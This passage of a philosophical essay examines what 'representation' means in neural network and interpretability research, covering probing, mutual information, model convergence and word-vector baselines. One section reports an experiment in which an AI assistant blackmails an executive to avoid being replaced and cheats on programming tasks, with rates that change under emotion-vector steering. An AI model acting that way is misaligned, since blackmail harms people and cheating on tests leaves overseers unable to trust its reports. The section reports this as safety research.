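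But somebody has to choose the goal and the decoder. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat trying to get through it, unless the rat could climb out. One researcher might say that a language model's goal is to predict the next token and another that it is to help the user, and they would disagree about which information is useful. Baker and colleagues accept that nothing at this level settles such disagreements. A state can also be useful and usable without having any effect.

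At the third level, a state has to make a difference to what the system does. Suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and judges which way most of them are drifting. Many of their neurons carry information about the direction of individual dots, but only those that affect the judgment count as representations at this level. Evidence of such effects lets researchers explain how the system actually performs a task and trace a particular error to the state that caused it. In neural networks, researchers get this evidence by patching, steering, or "stitching", which means feeding one network's activations into the later layers of another to see whether the second still performs well.

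Even so, knowing that a system uses a state doesn't reveal what the state is about. Biologists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and triggers the frog's attack. They still disagree about whether it represents food or just small moving objects. This level also leaves out states that matter only later, such as a foreign phrase someone has memorised by sound but doesn't yet understand.

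Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits different research. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Some marked a higher level for their thinking than for their publications, and nobody marked a lower one. The poll was informal and covered only one audience, but it suggests that researchers often have a more demanding concept in mind than their experiments can support.

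### When every cause becomes a representation

The philosopher William Ramsey complained in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that scientists use the word "representation" too freely. If a state is a representation because it responds to something and passes the effect on, then every intermediate cause is one. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa report in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that he wanted to exclude mere causal detectors.

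The electric current in a doorbell carries information about whether someone is pressing the button, in a format the bell can use, and the bell uses it. So it qualifies at all three of Baker and colleagues' levels, yet calling it a representation of a visitor explains nothing about how the doorbell works. Ramsey thinks a representation needs a "job description", an account of what a state does as a representation and not merely as a cause.

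Poldrack argues that states of neural networks meet this demand. In his example, a photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades. There are $256^{1{,}542{,}984}$ possible images of that size, far more than there are atoms in the universe, so no network could memorise the right answer for each one. A network can succeed only if its design and internal states reflect the structure of the physical world. Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must contain states with systematic causal, informational and structural relations to its surroundings, and that these states are legitimate representations.

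This makes a good case that a successful network's states mirror the world in some respects, but mirroring may not be enough for representation. A key works because its ridges match the pins of a lock, but few people would say that the key is about the lock. In more recent work, Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer argue that explanations based on "causal mediators" predict and explain as well as those based on neural representations. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Ramsey and Krakauer think the evidence for a representation should depend partly on how higher-level computations use the state.

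A more demanding sense of "representation" requires content that can be false, which the current in the doorbell doesn't have. Baker and colleagues' second and third levels leave some room for this sense.

They discuss a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces, and suppose that it responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information the region carries, it correctly represents "face or face-like object". If its task is to find other people, its response to an outlet is an error. But if a researcher chose that task, the researcher also decided what counts as an error, and an explanation of BERT's mistake can't rest on a standard chosen that way.

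### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained with different goals and on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Their evidence was that the activations of vision models and language models become more alike as the models improve.

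One way to measure this likeness is to take, say, a thousand photographs with captions. For each photograph, researchers find the ten others whose activations in the vision model are closest to it. They then find the ten captions whose activations in the language model are closest to the photograph's own caption, and count how many of the ten match. Averaged over $m$ photographs with $k$ neighbours each, the score is

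$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)| ,$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of neighbours in the two models. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, near and far.

Landau and Keren point out that "representation" in these measurements has its ordinary engineering sense of an internal encoding. The meaning shifts when Huh and colleagues use the measurements to argue that models are approaching the structure of a single underlying reality. They connect this to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories progressively reveal what the world is like. A theory can do that only if it is about the world, so for the comparison to hold, the activations must have content too.

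Similarity measurements cannot establish what a network represents. If two networks both respond to dogs, and also to horses in bad light, their patterns of similarity could match perfectly without showing whether the shared state represents "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". The networks could also agree and both be wrong, like two copies of the same inaccurate map. Landau and Keren allow a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) rejects the hypothesis, arguing further that the underlying reality is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

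The measurements have problems of their own. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. If two models' activations are unrelated, the covariance between any number in one and any number in the other should be zero, but in a finite sample it is always slightly off. With $d_x$ numbers in one model's activations and $d_y$ in the other's, there are $d_x d_y$ such pairs. In the simplest case, with $n$ samples, the squares of these chance covariances add up to an expected total of

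$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1} .$$

Even after CKA's scaling, the chance score grows roughly in proportion to the width of the activations divided by the number of samples. The neighbour score's chance level is only $k/(n-1)$, about 1% in the example above, whatever the models' width. Deeper models are also more likely to produce a good match by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

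To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each item had the wrong partner. They repeated the whole measurement, including the search for the best layers, on many such shuffles, and counted only similarity above a threshold set by the shuffled scores. The trend towards convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. The models' representations still overlapped significantly in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships".

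This correction may itself be too strong. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the loss of the trend to calibrating the best match over all layers. For the LLaMA-1 family of models, calibration turned an upward trend with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85), and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from properties of single models. When they prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had and compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end of the language models, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". They also note that the idealised models in the original hypothesis have the same distances between all items, whereas much of the evidence concerns only which items are near each other. Stretching the distances without changing their order would leave every item's neighbours the same.

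Landau and Keren take Gröger and colleagues' result as a sign that the problem of content has practical consequences. The result supports this less than they suggest. Gröger and colleagues measured chance resemblance between two models, and even a perfect calibrated score wouldn't show whether an activation stands for dogs or for dogs and some horses. Landau and Keren's main argument would apply to any measure of alignment, however accurate, so it doesn't need this result.

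### Representing fear and being afraid

The study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case, because Sofroniew and colleagues have evidence that the model uses the information as well as carries it, and they are careful about what they conclude. They took several precautions when they built their emotion vectors. The prompt for the stories prohibited the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the emotion had to come through in what the character did and thought. They ignored the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion would not yet be apparent, and removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral dialogues.

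Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect behaviour that matters for safety. In one scenario, the model plays an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. The emails show that another system is about to replace the assistant and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

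Without steering, the assistant blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of a typical activation's size raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Steering the opposite way with either vector reduced the rate to zero. Strong steering with the "angry" vector made blackmail less common, apparently because the assistant was too enraged to plan and told the whole company about the affair.

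Steering had a similar effect on cheating. In seven programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one example, the model cheated under "desperate" steering without any clear sign of desperation in what it wrote.

Sofroniew and colleagues call this pattern "functional emotions", meaning expression and behaviour "modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion" and mediated by representations of emotion concepts. They conclude only that models "represent emotion concepts in ways that influence behavior". Elsewhere they use bolder language, discussing how to train models for "healthier psychology". They also think the distinction between representing an emotion and having one may not be important for understanding a model's behaviour.

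Representing an emotion is still different from having it. A historian can represent a soldier's fear without being afraid, and several of the study's results suggest that the vectors work more like the historian's state than the soldier's. In a variant of the Tylenol prompt, the user reports feeling great after a life-threatening dose, yet the "terrified" reading rises while the model processes the message. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as an assessment of the situation. The same vectors also respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant, and the researchers found none specific to the assistant.

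The vectors follow whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, rather than a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more persistent state by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hid or didn't express what they felt. The probe did well on new examples of the same kind, but the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little emotional content. A person's fear usually lasts for a while, belongs to that person and is a fear of something, whereas a high reading on the "terrified" vector doesn't by itself show who is afraid or of what.

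The steering results are the best reason to think that emotion vectors do more than represent emotions. Adding the "desperate" vector makes the assistant act as a desperate person might, whereas thinking about a frightened soldier doesn't normally make a historian run away. Sofroniew and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to an author and the assistant to a character. An author writing a desperate character needs some state that produces desperate words and actions, but need not be desperate. On a theory that identifies emotions with what they do, this state plays part of the role of an emotion. It would still lack bodily effects and a single first-person perspective, and perhaps persistence. Concluding that the model is afraid therefore requires defending a theory of emotion as well as a steering experiment.

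The vectors also may not represent emotions at all. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that the method would recover any direction that correlates with emotional stories. A desperate character usually has few options left, so the "desperate" vector might track that kind of situation instead, and both interpretations predict most of the reported results. Decoding alone is even weaker evidence, since *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduces decoding results with fixed word vectors. Evidence that a vector is useful for steering therefore doesn't establish what the vector represents, or whether representing fear has anything to do with being afraid.

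### Representing and believing

The same gap separates representing that something is so from believing it. A model might have a state with the content "Paris is in Italy" while it is quoting someone, writing fiction or working out what would follow if this were true. Belief requires the state to play a particular role, and in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, restate them as follows:

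- **Accuracy:** the states should generally be true, and their truth should help to explain the system's success.
- **Coherence:** they should fit together, so that a system that represents a statement as true doesn't also represent its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** they should work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** they should typically help to produce the system's output.

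Researchers have looked for states like this by training probes on the activations for true and false statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". An early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, so it had not detected truth in general. Later researchers found directions that worked across several datasets, and intervening on those directions changed how a model treated a statement. One group found two directions, one for truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede see no consensus about whether language models have beliefs, and they cite an argument that the evidence about use is unclear.

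They also have doubts about the method. A direction that separates true statements from false ones might track what experts widely believe, because most examples in a dataset would get the same label either way. Even if the direction tracks truth, a state that meets the conditions might not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which is treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent, build a coherent defence on it and act on it throughout the trial without believing it. Acceptance changes with the stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts.

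A probe trained on a fixed list of sentences can't distinguish these. Friedman and Duede recommend that researchers start from behaviour and vary the kind of request, the tools available and the earlier conversation. This is good advice, but it doesn't count against looking inside the model. Researchers could vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see which changes the internal state. The objection shows a need for better probing experiments more than it shows that a belief couldn't be found among a model's activations.

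### Do scientists have one concept in mind?

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers to test how they apply the word. They chose not to recruit computer scientists, so the results bear only indirectly on AI research. Participants read about imaginary experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of things such as faces and houses. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale. Two were causal ("responding to", "processing"), three were intentional ("representing", "being about", "identifying"), and the sixth was "carrying information".

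A very large majority of respondents said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists judged a particular case, they agreed with the causal and informational descriptions and on average neither agreed nor disagreed with the intentional ones. Most answers clustered near the middle, so the neutral average wasn't the result of one camp agreeing strongly and another disagreeing. It made little difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole area. Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when the area responded only to faces, but among neuroscientists the effect was not statistically significant. Showing that the area contributed to a larger network had no detectable effect on their willingness to call the response a representation.

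In the last experiment, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Philosophers generally hold that a representation must be able to misrepresent, but neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the area had misrepresented anything. The philosophers in the experiment were less reluctant to say that it had.

Favela and Machery infer that the scientists' concept of representation is imprecise, perhaps too imprecise to distinguish a representation from a natural sign, such as smoke. Participants may instead have been cautious. Someone who wants evidence about what a brain area is for before calling its response a representation could sensibly answer "neither agree nor disagree" to a short story about a response to faces. Either way, the survey suggests that scientists who readily talk about representations don't necessarily mean something that can be false.

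Nina Poth and Annika Schuster think that AI researchers have their own concept of representation. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Poth and Schuster argue that representation in AI differs fundamentally from representation in cognitive science and scientific modelling in its semantic content, in whether it can misrepresent, and in how it is used. This view fits the engineering use well, since someone who calls an activation a representation because it is a convenient encoding makes no claim that a philosopher needs to dispute. It fits interpretability less well, because interpretability researchers explain mistakes and blackmail by what a model's states represent, much as cognitive scientists explain what people do. AI research seems to contain at least two concepts of representation, and researchers who use representations to explain behaviour in this way can't avoid questions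 about content by calling the word a technical term.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the ambiguity, at least in neuroscience. They say that talk of neural representations is meant to explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide, and that nobody yet knows what form those explanations will take, so a precise definition now might rule out the right candidates. Their example is cells in the retina, which respond to pressure as well as light. Scientists say that these cells represent light and not pressure, because only the response to light has a known role in vision. They couldn't have drawn that distinction by analysing the word "representation" before they knew anything about vision.

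Part of this defence also applies to AI. Researchers can record and change every activation in a network, but they still disagree about whether their explanations should refer to neurons, directions or curved surfaces, so it would be premature to insist on one definition for the whole field. But individual papers can still be precise about which concept they are using, as Baker and colleagues advise computer scientists to be, and this takes little effort even while the wider question is unsettled. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reject an "anything goes" approach, and their argument does not justify measuring representations in one sense and drawing conclusions about them in another.

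## When a state carries information about a property

Harding sets out three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its inputs. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding intends these as building blocks for different theories of representation, not as a complete definition. Researchers can test the first criterion without altering the network, which is probably why so many claims that a model "represents" something rest on it alone.

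### Information in bits

To carry information about something is to reduce uncertainty about it. If a property $Z$ has the value $z$ with probability $p(z)$, the uncertainty about it, called its *entropy*, is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z) .$$

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and so does whether a picture shows a dog, if someone picks the picture at random from 100 pictures of dogs and 100 of other things.

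Suppose a state $h$ in a network is active on 90 of the dog pictures and 10 of the others. Of the 100 pictures that activate it, 90% show dogs, and of the 100 that don't, 10% do. Either way, the uncertainty that remains once we know the state is

$$H(Z \mid h) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The *mutual information* between the property and the state is the drop in uncertainty:

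$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h) \approx 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

Now suppose the state is active exactly when the picture contains a fluffy texture. Of the 100 fluffy pictures, 90 show dogs and 10 show things like cats and rugs. Knowing the state removes all uncertainty about fluffiness, so the state carries a full bit about "fluffy" and only 0.53 bits about "dog".

Nobody can calculate $H(Z\mid h)$ like this for a real activation, because a list of thousands of numbers hardly ever takes the same value twice. A probe gives an estimate instead. For each activation it produces a probability $q(z\mid h)$ for each label, and its *cross-entropy loss* is the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this loss into two parts:

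$$\text{loss} = H(Z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big] .$$

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss therefore can't be lower than $H(Z\mid h)$, which means that

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - \text{loss} .$$

In the dog example, a probe that assigns a 90% probability to "dog" when the state is active and 10% when it isn't has a loss of 0.47 bits, so the bound is exact. A probe that assigns 99% and 1% is right just as often, but its overconfidence raises the loss to 0.68 bits, so it guarantees only 0.32 bits of information. Harding therefore counts activations as carrying information about a property if there is a probe whose loss on new examples is low enough. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent, since a better probe might succeed.

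Strictly, this information belongs to the whole range of activations, not to any single one. A single activation is a constant, and learning a constant reduces no uncertainty. Harding does define how much information one activation carries relative to a particular probe, but this measures how certain the probe's prediction is, not whether it is right. BERT's activation at "waltzes" therefore counts as highly informative whether the probe confidently predicts "verb" or "noun".

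### Why information is too cheap

Mutual information, like any statistical dependence, is symmetric. It is also the same for a state and its opposite. A state that was active on 10 of the dog pictures and 90 of the others would carry as much information about "dog" as the original state. The measure therefore doesn't settle whether activity stands for dogs or for their absence, and without knowing that, we can't identify which activations are mistaken. The ten non-dog pictures that activate the original state lower the score but do not count as errors.

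The amount of information also depends on the researcher's choice of inputs. If we add 800 pictures without dogs and the state responds to 10% of them, as before, the state carries about 0.21 bits about "dog" instead of 0.53. The network hasn't changed, and presumably neither has what its state is about.

The amount of information a state carries about each property doesn't settle which property is its content. Choosing the property about which the state carries the most information would select "fluffy" in the example. It would select a property of the picture in other cases too, because the state depends on dogs only through the picture, and the property of being a picture that activates this state always fits perfectly. Choosing the right property from these candidates is the disjunction problem.

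A layer can also easily carry information about a property, which matters when comparing layers. By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about anything beyond it, so if a layer computes $h$ from a text $S$, then $I(Z;h) \le I(Z;S)$. Pimentel and colleagues note that the layer also loses no information if no two sentences produce the same activations. They assume this is true of BERT, in which case its activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

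*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. For any two different prompts, the distance between their final states is a smooth function of the network's weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. The researchers found weights for which the distance isn't zero, so randomly chosen initial weights will almost surely give the two prompts different states. They also proved that ordinary training preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at a single layer.

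The proof makes Harding's first criterion, in its pure form, almost trivial to satisfy, because the model's final state carries all the information about a property that the prompt does, even before training. The proof doesn't cover models whose numbers have been deliberately rounded.

Pimentel and colleagues drew the radical conclusion that looking for grammar in activations may be poorly grounded, since we know in advance how much is there. Their experiments suggest instead that what probes measure in practice is closer to how *easily* someone can extract a property. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context, as a source of information about parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT scored higher in only five languages, by less than 9%, and slightly lower in the other six. In theory it can't score lower, because BERT's activations determine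 which word is present and so contain everything the fixed vector does. It scored lower because the probes had limited data and couldn't extract everything. Several proposals try to make this notion of ease precise.

### Control tasks and usable information

Probing had a problem with baselines from the start. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that many early probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. They think many of the old criticisms also apply to today's linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

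*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to check whether a probe has learned a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's states. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

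A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The more powerful probe's high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have memorised the real tags too. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

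Pimentel and colleagues object that memorisation is a normal part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't lose credit for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe, because the probe has to identify each word first, and the activation can make that easy or hard.

For questions about content, a more basic limitation is that a control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But in the case where only verbs end in "-s", a probe that reads just the ending will still be highly selective, because it handles words it has never seen. Researchers now tailor controls to particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026)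 uses probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and checks that the real probes beat probes trained on the shuffled labels.

*Usable information*, introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), replaces the ideal observer of Shannon's theory with a limited one. We first choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty $H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid h)$ is the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family can achieve, and the usable information is

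$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h) .$$

If the family contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a narrower family, the results are closer to what one would expect. For example, an encrypted document carries the same mutual information about its topic as the readable version, but much less usable information for anyone without the key.

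Suppose a state stores two independent random bits, $a$ and $b$, and the property is whether they differ. The state determines the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. But no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ helps predict whether they differ, so the information usable by a linear probe is zero. If the next layer computes the answer and stores it as a separate number, the usable information rises to one bit. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the processing only makes existing information more usable. Usable information is also asymmetric, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasises. How well a linear probe can predict the property from the state doesn't determine how well it could predict the state from the property.

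In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this framework to answer Pimentel and colleagues' doubts. They agreed that layers can't add mutual information and concluded that measuring it was never the purpose of probing. They also measured what an activation adds to a baseline, by giving one probe only the word's fixed vector, giving another both that vector and the activation, and taking the difference between their scores. Ordinary comparisons had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The new method showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the information that depends on context persists into deeper layers.

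Usable information is an improvement, but it is still "observer-relative", as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) puts it, and a researcher usually chooses the observer. Harding suggests treating probes as stand-ins for the network's later layers and allowing only probes that resemble what those layers could compute. The choice would then depend on the network rather than the researcher, but Harding considers how to specify the right family of probes an open problem.

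### A map of the world in Llama-2

A well-known probing result about the world outside text is reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. They report $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. $R^2$ is a measure of usable information for a suitably restricted family of probes.

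The probe on the largest model predicted the locations of places around the world with an $R^2$ of 0.91, and the years historical figures died with an $R^2$ of 0.84, for names it hadn't seen. Its $R^2$ was only 0.36 for locations within New York City. Nonlinear probes did little better, which suggests that the information is in a linear format. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that language models learn representations of space and time and have "basic ingredients of a world model".

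They also describe how their probe could succeed even if the model had no map. Suppose the model has one direction for each country, active when a place is in that country. A probe could then give the "France" direction a weight equal to France's latitude, do the same for every other country, and place each city at the centre of its country. In that case, they write, the model "does not actually represent space, only country membership", and the geometry is in the probe.

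To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the positions of places in that country. Their error score for a place is the fraction of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when they left the country out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and they admit that a hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders could produce the same result.

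### How much word associations already contain

A simpler explanation is that the probe picks up which words tend to occur together. Texts about places in one region share vocabulary for language, food and weather, and texts about people from one century share vocabulary for its events. Elan Barenholtz tested this in *World Properties without World Models* by replacing Llama-2's activations with static word vectors. Each word has a fixed list of 300 numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. No network processes the name. Its vector is the average of its words' vectors, so word order doesn't affect it.

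On Gurnee and Tegmark's data, with the same train-test split, static vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for place coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The published figures for Llama-2 are 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Word associations therefore account for a large part of the result but leave a substantial part unexplained.

Barenholtz looked at which words made this possible. The vectors for places further east are more similar to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the vectors for places further west are more similar to those for the names of American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words refers to a coordinate, but similarity to some of them correlates with one at up to 0.45.

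Some of the gap arises because an averaged name is ambiguous, so Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each of which belongs to one place or person. The table compares the representations on places and people with such a vector. "Order" is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting the average for each country or century.

| Representation | Places: $R^2$ (lat. / long.) | Median error | Order within country (lat. / long.) | Year of death: $R^2$ | Order within century |
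|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

The article vectors match the $R^2$ of Llama-2-7B on year of death and of the smaller model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. But Pythia's typical error is half that of the article vectors, so matching $R^2$ can hide a difference in precision.

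Most of the language models' advantage comes from choosing the right country or century. A predictor that is given only a place's country, and predicts that country's average position, reaches an $R^2$ of 0.96. One given only the century of death reaches 1.00 after rounding. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the correct country, the score for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. A map or a timeline should also help to order things within a country or a century, but every representation did poorly at this. All of them also failed when the probe had to predict positions on a continent missing from its training data, where guessing the average would have worked better.

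Barenholtz also removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict linearly, then trained a new probe on what was left. It ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, well above the original probe's 0.35 and 0.23. Differences between countries dominate the overall score, so training a probe to maximise that score does little to make it use finer detail. Llama-2 seems to carry a fair amount of information about position within countries that the standard probe misses, and static vectors account for only part of it. There was no such improvement within centuries.

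Barenholtz ran the same kind of test on claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported that a direction in 25 language models separates descriptions of pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger", from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and neutral events. Static vectors separated them with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, and the models with 0.91 to 1.00. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so guessing gives 0.5. Every model also distinguished pain from intense positive experiences, but static vectors did so only weakly.

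To study the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude, Barenholtz used stories about twelve emotions that another model had written under the same instructions, because the original stories aren't public. Static vectors distinguished each emotion from the rest with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. A direction made from only the vectors of the emotion words still reached 0.75 to 0.80. The vocabulary of a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife therefore still carries information about desperation, even when the word "desperate" is banned.

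Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack models of the world. The largest model in the study has 7 billion parameters, while the strongest claims concern much larger ones. The article vectors have an unfair advantage because they come with each place already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the data, but averaging words discards their order and probably understates what word associations can do. The study also leaves out places in the United States and the release dates of artworks, which *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses to look for curved structures for space and time in Llama-2-7B. Averaged vectors can't be used to test results from steering, or results where little but a number changes in the wording, as in the Tylenol prompts.

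Much earlier work lacked this comparison. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compared its probes for city locations with probes trained on shuffled coordinates, which rules out luck and memorisation as explanations but not word associations. Barenholtz recommends reporting results from static vectors alongside every decoding result, which is easy enough that researchers have little excuse not to do it.

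The static vectors do carry information about latitude, and they satisfy Harding's first criterion in the same way as Llama-2 does, though to a lesser degree. If meeting that criterion were enough to represent space, a table of averaged word vectors would represent space too.

### What representational analyses overlook

Decoding can succeed even on static vectors, where nobody would expect a map. Analyses can also miss information that a network relies on. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer was an easy, linear function of the input, and the other was a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network learned to answer both questions perfectly on new examples.

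In the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations, and the hard one for only about 5%. Methods that look for the largest sources of variation therefore found clear clusters for the easy answer and hardly any sign of the hard one, even though the network computed both answers from this layer with a weighted sum. Similarity scores were also misleading. A network trained on both questions scored as very similar to one trained only on the easy question, and networks trained only on the same hard question didn't score as especially similar to one another.

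Lampinen and colleagues trace the bias partly to the order of learning, since networks tend to learn easy properties first. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that networks can compute a nonlinear property in several incompatible ways, which spreads its effects over more dimensions. The team found similar biases in transformers and image networks.

These results count against some methods more than others. A probe trained for the hard answer would have succeeded, because the network's own output layer is such a probe. The usable information was all there, but it accounted for little of the variation. However, someone has to think of the property before training a probe for it. Methods that work without labels are more likely to miss such a property. These presumably include sparse autoencoders, since an autoencoder improves its reconstruction more by capturing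 large variations than small ones. Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the properties that are easiest to detect. Interventions only partly help, because researchers usually use the same tools to choose what to intervene on.

Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step depends on the hidden values, but someone without the key could not read them from the intermediate numbers. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most practical uses, and trained networks are unlikely to work this way. Still, it shows that a system can use information systematically without storing it in a format a simple probe could read.

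### Is carrying information intentional?

If "represents" means only "carries information about", then it isn't an intentional notion, because it has none of the marks that Chisholm's work suggests. Exceptions to the correlation between a state and a property reduce the amount of information the state carries, but they aren't errors. A property that every input lacks has zero entropy, so no state can carry information about it. A state also carries the same amount of information about any two properties that always occur together in the data.

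Dretske's indication requires a law, whereas mutual information requires only a pattern in a sample. Usable information looks more like aboutness because it also has a direction and a reader, but it measures only how well the reader can predict. A reader's ability to predict "dog" from a state most of the time doesn't give that state the function of being active for dogs.

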